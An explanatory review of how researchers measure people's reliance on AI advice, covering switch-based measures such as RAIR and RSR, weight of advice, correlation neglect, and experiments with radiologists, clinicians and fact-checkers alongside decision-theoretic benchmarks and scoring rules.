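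The model assumes that advice seems more or less convincing to a person, and that they follow it if it is convincing enough. Right advice tends to be more convincing, but the two kinds overlap, and how convincing each is varies along a bell curve of the same width. Two numbers then describe the person:

- *sensitivity*: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)
- *response bias*: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

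The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0. In the example, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.25) is −0.67, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.93 and a bias of about 0.21. A sensitivity of zero would mean people followed right and wrong advice equally often. A positive bias means they leaned against following advice.

People could make more accurate final decisions here without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would follow 68% of right advice and 32% of wrong advice, and final accuracy would be 81.1%. The best bias for these cases is about −0.65, because the AI is right in most of the disagreements. With that bias, people would follow 87% of right advice and 58% of wrong advice, and final accuracy would be 82.2%. Their RSR would fall from 0.75 to 0.42, so a researcher who looked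 only at over-reliance would think their decisions had become worse.

Real participants tend to be less sensitive than those in the example. In Berger and colleagues' 10 datasets, people switched to right advice 34% of the time on average and to wrong advice 20% of the time, which implies a sensitivity of about 0.4 and a bias against advice of about 0.6. What would improve accuracy varies between tasks. On fake hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, simply following more advice would have raised accuracy considerably. On book reviews, where both were right more than 80% of the time, people already had almost no bias and would have needed to be much better at telling right advice from wrong to match the tie-break arrangement.

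Berger and colleagues also compared people with high, medium and low unaided accuracy. Those with low accuracy had the most to gain from leaning towards the AI, but the researchers found no systematic difference in bias between the groups. Explanations did not consistently change sensitivity or bias either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that researchers should report both sensitivity and bias, because accuracy and agreement rates don't show whether an interface has changed how much evidence people require. It also finds that expertise doesn't protect people from such shifts.

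### An experiment with RAIR and RSR

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people recruited through Prolific and analysed the answers of 199. Each person judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. One group saw only the AI's prediction, while the other also saw the words that had influenced it, highlighted in the text. The AI was right on 86% of reviews overall, but the researchers chose reviews for the study so that exactly half of the advice was wrong.

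| | Prediction only | Prediction and highlighted words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |
| Sensitivity, calculated from the averages | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Bias against advice, calculated from the averages | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The group with an RSR of 71.9% followed 30% of right advice and 28% of wrong advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their RSR was high because they usually kept their first answer, whatever the AI predicted. The paper's interpretation, that the high RSR is a sign people could recognise wrong advice, therefore seems mistaken.

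The highlighted words raised RAIR by 9 points, a result of borderline statistical significance, and had no detectable effect on RSR. Schemmer and colleagues argue that people must therefore have become more selective, since following more advice of every kind would have lowered RSR. This argument is fairly weak on its own, because a small fall in RSR could easily have gone undetected. The accuracy figures are better evidence. After seeing the advice, people shown highlighted words became more accurate by 2.5 points, while those not shown them became less accurate by 1.6. Because half the advice was wrong, people could not have gained just by following more of it. But the effect is small, and the two groups' final scores did not differ significantly.

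Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if it produces complementarity. Neither group met that standard, even though the AI they had to outperform was no more accurate than chance on these 16 reviews.

### Measuring reliance without a first answer

Researchers cannot calculate RAIR or RSR from experiments that show the advice together with the case. For these experiments, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) uses four outcomes: following right advice, following wrong advice, overriding right advice and overriding wrong advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues want researchers to report separately how much advice people follow and how well they choose which advice to follow.

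Suppose an AI is right on 7 of 10 cases and a person follows its advice on 7. The person's accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending on which three recommendations they override. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58%.

The same accuracy can also result from different behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine people who follow a 70%-accurate AI half the time at random, and so score 50%. With one kind of explanation, they follow only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. With another, they follow 90%, and the 10% they override are all correct. Both explanations raise accuracy to 60%, but only the first helps people judge when to believe the AI.

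People who follow too little of the AI's advice cannot achieve complementarity. The minimum share of recommendations followed is twice the AI's accuracy minus 100%, which is 40% for an AI that is right 70% of the time and 80% for one that is right 90% of the time. Below that share, people necessarily override more right recommendations than wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest treating reliance as excessive if people follow the AI's advice more often than it is right. By this standard, the people in the 1,000-decision example over-rely slightly, because they agree with 82.2% of the advice and the AI is right 80% of the time. Yet they reject the advice in 40% of the cases where only the AI was right.

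Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score, Q, for how well people choose which advice to follow. It runs from 0 for the worst accuracy possible, given how much advice they follow, to 1 for the best. The researchers recommend Q for comparing studies because, they say, it does not depend on the AI's accuracy, but the score expected by chance does. When people follow more advice than the AI gets right, those who can't tell right advice from wrong have an expected Q equal to the AI's error rate. In an earlier experiment that the researchers reanalysed, the AI was right about 67% of the time and people followed 86% of its advice, including 85% of the right advice and 87% of the wrong advice. Their Q was 0.29, slightly below the chance level of 0.33. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the chance level would have been 0.20, and the same Q would have been better than chance.

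### Seven clinical datasets

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, use all eight patterns to work out when complementarity occurs. If people never change an answer that the AI shares, two conditions are necessary and sufficient:

- *human correction*: people reject wrong advice in favour of their own right answer more often than they reject right advice (90 > 88 in the example)
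- *algorithmic correction*: people switch to right advice more often than they switch to wrong advice (132 > 30)

If the AI is more accurate than the person, human correction guarantees algorithmic correction, so researchers need to check only human correction. The reverse holds if the person is more accurate. If people sometimes change their answer when the AI agrees with it, the margin in each condition must be larger than the net number of right answers they lose through these changes.

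Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical datasets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw advice from a real or simulated AI, and then made a final diagnosis. The RAIR and RSR figures below are calculated from the counts they report.

| Diagnosis | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | RAIR | RSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee injuries (MRI) | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
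| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Bleeding risk (endoscopy) | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Bowel inflammation (endoscopy) | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Spinal fractures (X-ray) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |
| Severity of colitis (endoscopy) | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Colorectal lesions (endoscopy) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |

Only the last three show complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians failed to correct its errors. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

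The counts don't support this explanation well. In the four failures, clinicians kept 85% to 91% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, compared with 64% to 90% in the successes. They lost more by rejecting right advice. On the knee scans, for example, they rejected it 238 times and accepted it only 46 times. The clinician was right at first and the AI wrong in only 223 cases, so even rejecting the wrong advice every time could not have made up for those 238 losses. The same is true of the heart rhythms and the bleeding risk.

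A stronger AI may well make people less vigilant in other settings. But it also makes complementarity harder to achieve even if people's behaviour stays the same, as the example with the 84% AI shows. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to vary the AI's accuracy while keeping the cases and the kind of participant the same, but these seven datasets differ in all three.

The colitis results also show that people can reach complementarity without meeting most definitions of appropriate reliance on AI. Clinicians rejected correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it. They still beat the AI because they were more accurate initially and kept most of their correct answers.

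### Small denominators, first answers and hindsight

RAIR and RSR often depend on few cases. In the 1,000-decision example, RSR uses only 120 decisions, which gives a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. RSR is even harder to measure for each participant. If 50 people made 20 decisions each, they would have an average of 2.4 cases that count towards RSR, and about 8% of them would have none. Cases that count towards RSR also become rarer as AI improves.

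With so few cases per person, the method of averaging can change the result. Suppose one participant switches to correct advice in the only case that counts towards RAIR, and another switches in 2 of 9. Pooling their decisions gives a RAIR of 30%, but averaging their individual scores gives 61%.

The cases that count also differ from person to person. An expert's wrong first answers are likely to be on hard cases, where right advice may be difficult to recognise. Experts could therefore have a lower RAIR than novices even if they are just as willing to take advice.

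Both measures also require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, which can make them stick to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this is partly why RAIR was so low in their experiment. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many workplaces nobody records a decision before consulting the AI. They reanalysed an experiment that compared answering before seeing the advice with seeing the advice first. People who answered first followed a smaller share of the advice, and that share was closer to the AI's accuracy of 59%, but their final decisions were less accurate.

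Asking for a second answer also gives people a second look at the case. In the colitis study, clinicians gave 70 more right answers after the advice than before it. Of these, 33 came from cases where only the clinician or only the AI had been right at first. The other 37 came from cases where both had been right or both had been wrong, which RAIR and RSR exclude. The clinicians may have noticed something new when they looked again. If so, some of their switches to right advice probably had the same cause, but RAIR counts them as reliance on the AI. A control group who answered twice without advice would show how often a second look alone changes an answer.

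Finally, all these measures judge people by whether the advice turned out to be right, which people could not know when they decided. Suppose the participants in the 1,000-decision example could not tell when the AI was wrong or when they were wrong themselves. Their best strategy would be to copy the AI every time, since it is right more often than they are. This would give them a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and all 120 cases where only they had been right would count as over-reliance, even though they had made the best choice available. Some researchers avoid this problem by judging reliance by the payoff a person could have expected at the time. Schemmer and colleagues accept that some AI errors follow no pattern a person could detect, so they treat a score of 1 on both measures as a theoretical ideal.

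## Measuring how far advice moves a numerical judgement

When the answer is a number, people can move part of the way towards the advice, so counting switches is no longer enough. Researchers usually measure the movement with the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone estimates that a jar holds 40 jellybeans, sees an AI's estimate of 70 and changes their answer to 50. Their answer moved by 10, and the gap between their first estimate and the AI's was 30, so the weight on the advice is one third. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it.

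The final answer alone may not show how far advice moved a person's judgement. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which describes an experiment on apartment prices, points out that a person can end up close to a model's prediction without giving it much weight. If the advice is 70, someone who moves from 40 to 69 gives it a weight of 0.97, while someone who starts at 69 and stays there gives it a weight of 0.

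### Where the ratio misleads

The weight is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, even though the agreement may have made the person more confident.

When the first answer and the advice are close but not equal, small changes can produce large weights. Someone who starts at 40, sees advice of 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of 3. If ten other people each have a weight of 0.3, this one answer raises the average from 0.3 to 0.55. To limit this effect, researchers commonly set negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *GPT has become financially literate* (2023) does this in an experiment that gave people GPT's answer to a savings problem.

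The apartment-price experiment used absolute values instead. With this measure, someone who moves from 40 to 30 after advice of 70 gets a weight of one third, even though they moved away from the advice. Such moves seem to be uncommon. In the *(De)Noise* (2024) experiment, people moved most of their estimates towards the machine's, left a sizeable share unchanged and moved few in the opposite direction.

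The ratio also assumes that there is only one piece of advice and that everyone sees it. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, asked 69 people to play a city manager and forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. The researchers wrote the advice beforehand and labelled it as coming from the city's own AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. When both AIs gave advice, the researchers estimated a separate weight for each and one for the person's first forecast, which received about a third of the total weight. In ten other rounds, participants could see the personal AI's advice only if they typed a code of 4 to 10 characters within 8 or 10 seconds. Some did not try, and others failed. Recording a weight of 0 for these people would group them with people who saw the advice and rejected it.

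An average weight can also hide differences between people. If half the participants ignore the advice and half copy it, the average weight is 0.5, the same as if everyone moved halfway to the AI's prediction. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) avoids this by first reporting how many people changed their answer, and then the spread of weights among those who did.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

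Much of the earlier research asked whether people give less weight to an algorithm than to a person. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported *algorithm aversion*, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, *algorithm appreciation*. In their eight experiments, summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. They did so when judging a visual stimulus (202 people), forecasting the popularity of songs (215 people) and predicting romantic attraction, where other researchers had expected aversion.

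The two findings are compatible, because people in the first case had watched the algorithm fail. In another of the eight experiments, with 403 people, appreciation weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between the algorithm's and another person's. The task can also matter. In the 2021 study, more people changed their answers for an AI than for a human adviser on questions about art, cities and census data, but fewer did so when detecting sarcasm.

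Labelling advice as coming from a chatbot rather than a human may make little difference to how much people use it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes the older evidence as mixed, but says that recent studies increasingly find that people use advice from algorithms and chatbots about as much as advice from humans. These findings don't show whether people use the advice well, since giving an AI and a human the same weight is a mistake if one is much more accurate than the other.

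### How much weight the AI should get

The best weight depends on how large the two sides' errors are and how closely they are related. Suppose the person's estimates typically miss by σ_P and the AI's by σ_A, neither is too high or too low on average, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. If the final answer gives weight *w* to the AI and 1 − *w* to the person's first answer, its average squared error is

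(1 − w)²σ_P² + w²σ_A² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Pσ_A

Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

w = (σ_P² − ρσ_Pσ_A) / (σ_P² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Pσ_A)

If the person typically misses by 20 and the AI by 10, and their errors are independent, the best weight on the AI's prediction is 400/500, or 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is (400 − 100)/(500 − 200), or 1.0, so the person does best by copying the AI. The table shows the typical error for several weights.

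| Weight on the AI | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore it) | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| One third | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| 1 (copy it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If the errors are independent, any weight between 0.6 and 1 on the AI's estimate produces complementarity. Someone who moves halfway to the AI's estimate greatly improves their own but still does worse than the AI. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, no weight produces complementarity. A correlation this high is plausible, since Steyvers and colleagues estimated about 0.4 between people and image classifiers.

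The table also shows that groups with the same average weight of 0.5 can differ in accuracy. With independent errors, the typical error is 11.2 if everyone moves halfway to the AI's prediction, but 15.8 if half the group ignores the prediction and half copies it.

The best weight can exceed 1. At a correlation of 0.8 it is 1.33, so a person whose first estimate was 40 should respond to advice of 70 by answering 80. The person and the AI then tend to err in the same direction, and the person errs by more, so the gap between their estimates indicates which way the AI is wrong. A researcher who automatically caps weights at 1 would hide such responses.

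An experimenter can calculate these weights from scored answers, but participants can't unless they learn how accurate they and the AI are. The formula also gives the same weight for every case, while a person who knows which of their estimates are guesses should give the AI more weight on those.

### Counting the same evidence twice

*Correlation neglect* means overlooking the correlation between one's own errors and the AI's. A doctor and an AI may agree about an X-ray because both relied on the same shadow, but the doctor may treat the agreement as independent confirmation. In the example above, someone who ignored the correlation of 0.5 would give the AI a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.0. Correlation neglect can therefore make people rely on the AI too little as well as too much.

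*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* measures the overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It describes each source by its *precision*, which is 1 divided by its average squared error. If τ₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's, a person who ignores the overlap has an average squared error of

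1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The first term is the error they would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. If all three precisions are 1, the person alone and the AI alone each have an average squared error of 0.50. The results for the two together are:

| Overlap | Person who ignores it | Person who allows for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
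| 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.49 |

At 90% overlap, advice from an AI that is as accurate as the person makes the person's judgement less accurate. The AI's new information could have lowered the error by 0.01, but double-counting the shared information adds 0.05. A person who allowed for the overlap would never do worse after seeing the advice, so in this model all the harm comes from misusing it.

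### Radiologists with AI predictions and patient histories

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how professionals combine their own judgement with AI predictions. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients and give the probability of each abnormality. The radiologists worked in four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The AI's predictions were based only on the X-ray, so the clinical history gave radiologists information the AI lacked.

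The researchers split the radiologists between three designs:

- 159 read 60 patients each, 15 in every condition, and never saw the same patient twice.
- 33 read 60 patients in all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart.
- 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then the same patients with it.

The first design avoids any effect of memory. The other two show how the same radiologist's judgement of the same patient changes, which the researchers needed to know to estimate how much weight radiologists gave the AI. The two-week gap seems to have prevented memory effects, because radiologists' judgements moved towards the predictions on the screen but not towards those they had seen in earlier sessions.

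The researchers scored the answers against the average opinion of five chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Showing the radiologists its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%, but did not significantly improve their accuracy. Showing them the clinical history did improve their accuracy, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' average opinion.

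The AI's predictions had no average effect because their benefits and harms cancelled out. Confident predictions that an abnormality was absent helped, while uncertain predictions did harm. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but harmed the judgements of those who had been confident that there was no abnormality.

To estimate how radiologists weighed the AI, the researchers used odds instead of the weight-of-advice ratio. A probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1, and independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add up:

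log odds after the advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds before it)

Someone who correctly combined two independent sources would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI and 0.88 on their own reading. Suppose a radiologist thinks a disease has a 30% probability, and the AI's prediction is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. Weights of 1 would raise the probability to 63%, but the estimated weights raise it to only about 40%.

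In the best-fitting model, radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, a broader form of correlation neglect that the researchers call signal dependence neglect. Too little weight alone cannot explain why the AI's predictions did harm, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still benefits, though less than they could.

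This mistake can lead people to move their estimates in the wrong direction. For example, if 15% of patients have an abnormality and a radiologist who sees a faint shadow estimates 50%, an AI prediction of 30% looks like extra evidence of disease because it is twice the usual rate. But if the AI usually gives 50% for such shadows, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. In 22.5% of the study's assessments, the AI's prediction pointed in the opposite direction from what it really implied, and seeing it made radiologists less accurate.

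The weight of 0.26 is less certain than the general pattern. A model in which radiologists fully allowed for the overlap gives 0.53, although that model fitted much worse, and the researchers had not preregistered this analysis. The AI was an algorithm published in 2019, so the experiment is better evidence about how radiologists use predictions than about what current AI could add.

The researchers also calculated the best way to assign cases, using a common finding, airspace opacity, as their main example. Even if missing it were extremely harmful, radiologists would handle only about half the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists correctly combined their own judgement with the AI's, many more cases would go to radiologists who could see its prediction.

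### Predicting accuracy from the AI's probability

Nobody could compare the arrangements until the radiologists had worked under each one. In their fact-checking experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tried to predict how well people would do under untested arrangements.

Participants saw a statement, GPT-4o's probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search, then gave their own probability. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification, and more accurate probabilities gave them a higher chance of winning another $20. The researchers had calibrated GPT-4o's probabilities, so about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% were true.

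The method relies on one curve, V(*x*), which is the share of statements people classify correctly when the AI shows them a probability of *x*. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The table gives four points on the curve, next to the accuracy of following the AI, which is the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | People shown this probability, V(x) | Following the AI |
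| --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 73% | 76% |
| 50% | 62% | 50% |
| 57% | 64% | 57% |
| 81% | 79% | 81% |

To get the most correct answers, the AI should decide wherever the last column is higher, and people should decide the rest. The two are equal at about 33% and 69%, so people should decide the statements between those limits.

The curve also shows that it is best to give people the AI's exact probability. Suppose the AI gives half of a set of statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. If people see these figures, they will be right on about 76% of the statements. If they see only the average, 52.5%, the curve predicts they will be right on about 63%. V(x) bends upwards at both ends, so its value at an average probability is always lower than the average of its values at the separate probabilities.

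This calculation assumes that V(x) stays the same however the AI's information reaches people. For example, people who see 57% must do equally well whether that is the AI's probability for the statement itself or the average for a mixed group of statements. The assumption can fail when people and the AI find the same cases easy. Suppose a person always knows exactly what the AI knows. They can only guess when the AI's probability for a statement is 50%, but they will get every statement right when the 50% they see is an average of some statements at 0% and others at 100%.

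### Testing five policies

In the second stage, about 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order. Under the "three levels" policy, people saw one of three probabilities (24%, 57% or 81%), each the average for a group of statements. The accuracy figures include the statements that the AI decided.

| Policy | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
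| AI decides confident cases, people see its probability on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people get no advice on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without advice | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed results, even though the method uses data from only one arrangement. The third prediction was the easiest because it repeats the first stage. The three-level policy tested the assumption more directly. People who saw 24% and 81% as group averages were right on 73% and 78% of statements, compared with predictions of 73% and 79%.

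The method did worse at predicting how much people gain from advice. It predicted that showing people the AI's probability would raise their accuracy by 6.2 points, but it rose by 3.5. People without advice did better than expected, probably because statements that the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for them. This is a small violation of the assumption. Larger violations are likely where people and the AI study the same evidence, as with the chest X-rays, so the method may be less accurate there.

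GPT-4o alone would have been right on 73.3% of statements, so advice helped people but did not produce complementarity when they judged every statement themselves. Dividing the statements between people and the AI did produce it. Showing people the AI's probability on their share added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. As in the radiology experiment, most of the benefit came from deciding whether a person or the AI should handle each case.

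### Why people under-responded to the AI

When GPT-4o gave confident predictions, participants would have done better by following them. One possible reason is that they put in less effort, since they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave a 100% probability that it was true than when it gave 50%. But the researchers estimate that this drop in effort barely reduced the quality of participants' own information overall.

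People may also have trusted the AI too little or themselves too much. Either could produce a low weight of advice. To separate them, the researchers used the condition without advice to estimate how informative people's own judgements were, and compared people's responses to each source with the ideal response. Correcting the response to the AI would have raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised it by 1.7. Correcting both would have raised it by 2.2. The first-stage answers also suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements that participants called definitely false were true.

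Fitting a simple log-odds equation to both experiments gives these weights:

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideal for independent sources | 1 | 1 |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| Fact-checking participants | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Both groups favoured their own information, but for different reasons. The radiologists gave it roughly the right weight and neglected the AI, while the fact-checkers gave the AI nearly enough weight but gave their own information too much. Evidence of the AI's accuracy might therefore help radiologists, while fact-checkers might need evidence of their own mistakes. The researchers suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, and that amateurs do the reverse. This is plausible, but the experiments also differed in task, AI and estimation method, so a direct test would need professionals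 and amateurs to do the same task.

### Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol

The researchers used the same curve to project that people would have almost nothing to add to GPT-5.6 Sol. They kept V(x) from 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's for 5,000 of the statements.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
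| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |

Having people make every decision with advice would be slightly better than using the AI alone for GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse for Sol, because Sol is confident much more often and people respond too little to confident advice. The statements Sol is uncertain about also mostly fall near the limits of 33% and 69%, where people are barely more accurate than the AI, so giving those statements to people adds almost nothing.

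Even that small gain may be an overestimate. GPT-4o had not searched the web, so when it gave a probability of 50%, participants could often improve on it by looking the statement up. Sol had already searched, so the statements to which it still gives 50% are probably harder for a person with Google than those to which GPT-4o gave 50%. If so, V(50%) would be lower than the 62% measured in 2024.

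## Comparing people with the best possible use of the advice

A person can follow wrong advice and still have made the best choice available, for example if the AI is usually right and they cannot tell when it is wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, give the example of someone who sees a weather forecast, takes an umbrella and stays dry. Whether that was a good decision depends on the forecast and how bad it would be to get wet, not on whether it rained.

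### What participants need to know

To find the best choice, an experimenter has to set out the whole problem that the participant faces. Hullman and colleagues divide a decision problem into five parts, which they illustrate with a person deciding whether to book a flight:

- *uncertain state*: what the person does not know (whether the flight will be late)
- *signals*: information about the state (the airline, the time of day, an AI's prediction)
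- *data-generating model*: how often each state occurs with each signal
- *actions*: what the person can do (book or not)
- *scoring rule*: the payoff for each action in each state

Their example uses these payoffs, in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If the probability of a delay is *q*, booking earns 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and not booking earns −0.5 + 1.3*q*. The two are equal when *q* is about 36%. At 40%, a participant should therefore not book, although the flight will probably be on time. An experimenter who scored only whether choices matched the outcome would mark that choice wrong six times out of ten.

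Participants also need some way to estimate *q*. Suppose they learn only that the AI is right 80% of the time, for late and punctual flights alike. If half of all flights are late, a predicted delay means an 80% chance of one, and they shouldn't book. If only 10% are late, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 31%

and they should book. Participants who don't know how common delays are have to guess, and a bad guess is not evidence that they reason badly or trust the AI too much. The experimenter can solve this by giving the overall rate, by letting people study past flights with known outcomes, or by showing them the probability of a delay directly.

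Hullman and colleagues describe four ways that participants who have this information can fall short of the best score. They may start with a wrong idea of how common delays are (*prior loss*), misread the display (*receiver loss*), combine the two incorrectly (*updating loss*), or choose the wrong action given their own estimate (*optimisation loss*). They may also have misunderstood the instructions, which can look like any of the four.

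### Ten experiments out of 39

Hullman and colleagues applied this standard to 46 experiments published between 2018 and 2021, taken from the survey by Lai and colleagues. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer that participants were uncertain about, and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Of these 39, participants had enough information to identify the best decision in every condition in only 7, and in some conditions in another 3. Four more described their procedure too vaguely to judge.

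A common mistake was to tell participants how accurate the AI had been on other data when its accuracy in the experiment was different. Cabrera and colleagues also made this mistake in their later study, where they overstated the AI's accuracy. Participants who believed the instructions would have had good reason to follow more of the AI's advice than was wise.

These gaps matter when researchers claim that people relied on the AI too much or too little. A randomised experiment that compares people's accuracy with and without the AI can still show whether the AI improved it, whatever participants knew.

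Participants bring their own knowledge to an experiment. A doctor knows roughly how common a disease is, and using that knowledge is part of the job. Hullman and colleagues argue that when participants rely on such knowledge, the experimenter is also testing whether their beliefs match the dataset. This is a serious problem even with experts, because if an experimenter includes many more sick patients than a clinic would see and doesn't mention it, doctors who know the usual rate will score worse.

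### Paying for accuracy

Participants can aim for the best score only if they know how the experimenter will score them. Of the 39 experiments, 7 used the same rule to pay people and to analyse their answers, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers that used paid online workers to study decisions made with AI. Of these papers, 52 reported bonuses, but only 5 discussed how the researchers had explained the payment to participants.

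A payment rule can make a choice sensible even though the analysis treats it as a mistake. Bansal and colleagues, for example, paid a bonus for scoring above 90% on reviews where the AI was right 84% of the time. A participant who expected to finish just below 90% had a reason to gamble on overriding the AI, even if that lowered their expected accuracy.

When participants report a probability, experimenters can use a *proper scoring rule*, which gives people the best expected score when they report what they believe. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied one such rule by picking a red or blue urn at random and asking participants how likely it was to be the red one. A participant who reports a probability *q* of red gets a 1 − (1 − *q*)² chance of an $8 prize if the urn was red, and a 1 − *q*² chance if it was blue. The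 table shows the chances for someone who believes the probability of red is 80%. The last column shows a simpler rule that is not proper, which gives a chance of *q* if the urn was red and 1 − *q* if it was blue.

| Reported probability | Prize chance if red | Prize chance if blue | Overall chance | Overall chance, simpler rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% | 74% |
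| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% | 68% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% | 62% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% | 56% |

Participants do best under the proper rule by giving their honest answer, 80%, and under the simpler rule by claiming to be certain. But the proper rule's penalty for a small misreport is tiny, since reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning by only 1 percentage point.

Danz and colleagues told students the true probability that an urn had been selected and asked them to report it back. They told all the students that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Among students who also saw the exact chances of winning for each answer, 42% of reports were false, compared with 22% among those who didn't. The extra false reports were mostly too close to 50%, probably because people wanted a better chance of winning if the less likely urn came up.

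Under a proper scoring rule, participants can identify the best answer without knowing the formula, as long as they believe that reporting their true probability gives them the best expected score. For probability questions, it therefore seems better to tell them this clearly and leave out the numerical details, although doing so seems to conflict with the advice to tell participants the scoring rule.

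### Baseline, benchmark and two kinds of loss

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, apply the same approach to reliance. They imagine a rational decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and must choose one of the two answers. This decision-maker doesn't know the ground truth but does know how often each side is right in cases of that kind. The researchers then compare four scores:

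- *rational baseline* (R₀): always following the person or always following the AI, whichever scores better
- *rational benchmark* (R): choosing the answer with the better expected score in each kind of case
- *mis-reliant benchmark* (Rₘ): following the AI in the same share of disagreements as real participants did, but in the best cases for it
- *behavioural performance* (B): what real participants scored

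The baseline is the same as max(H, AI), so B > R₀ means complementarity. The difference R − R₀ is the most that combining the two answers could add. Guo and colleagues use it to express two losses as shares of the possible gain:

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

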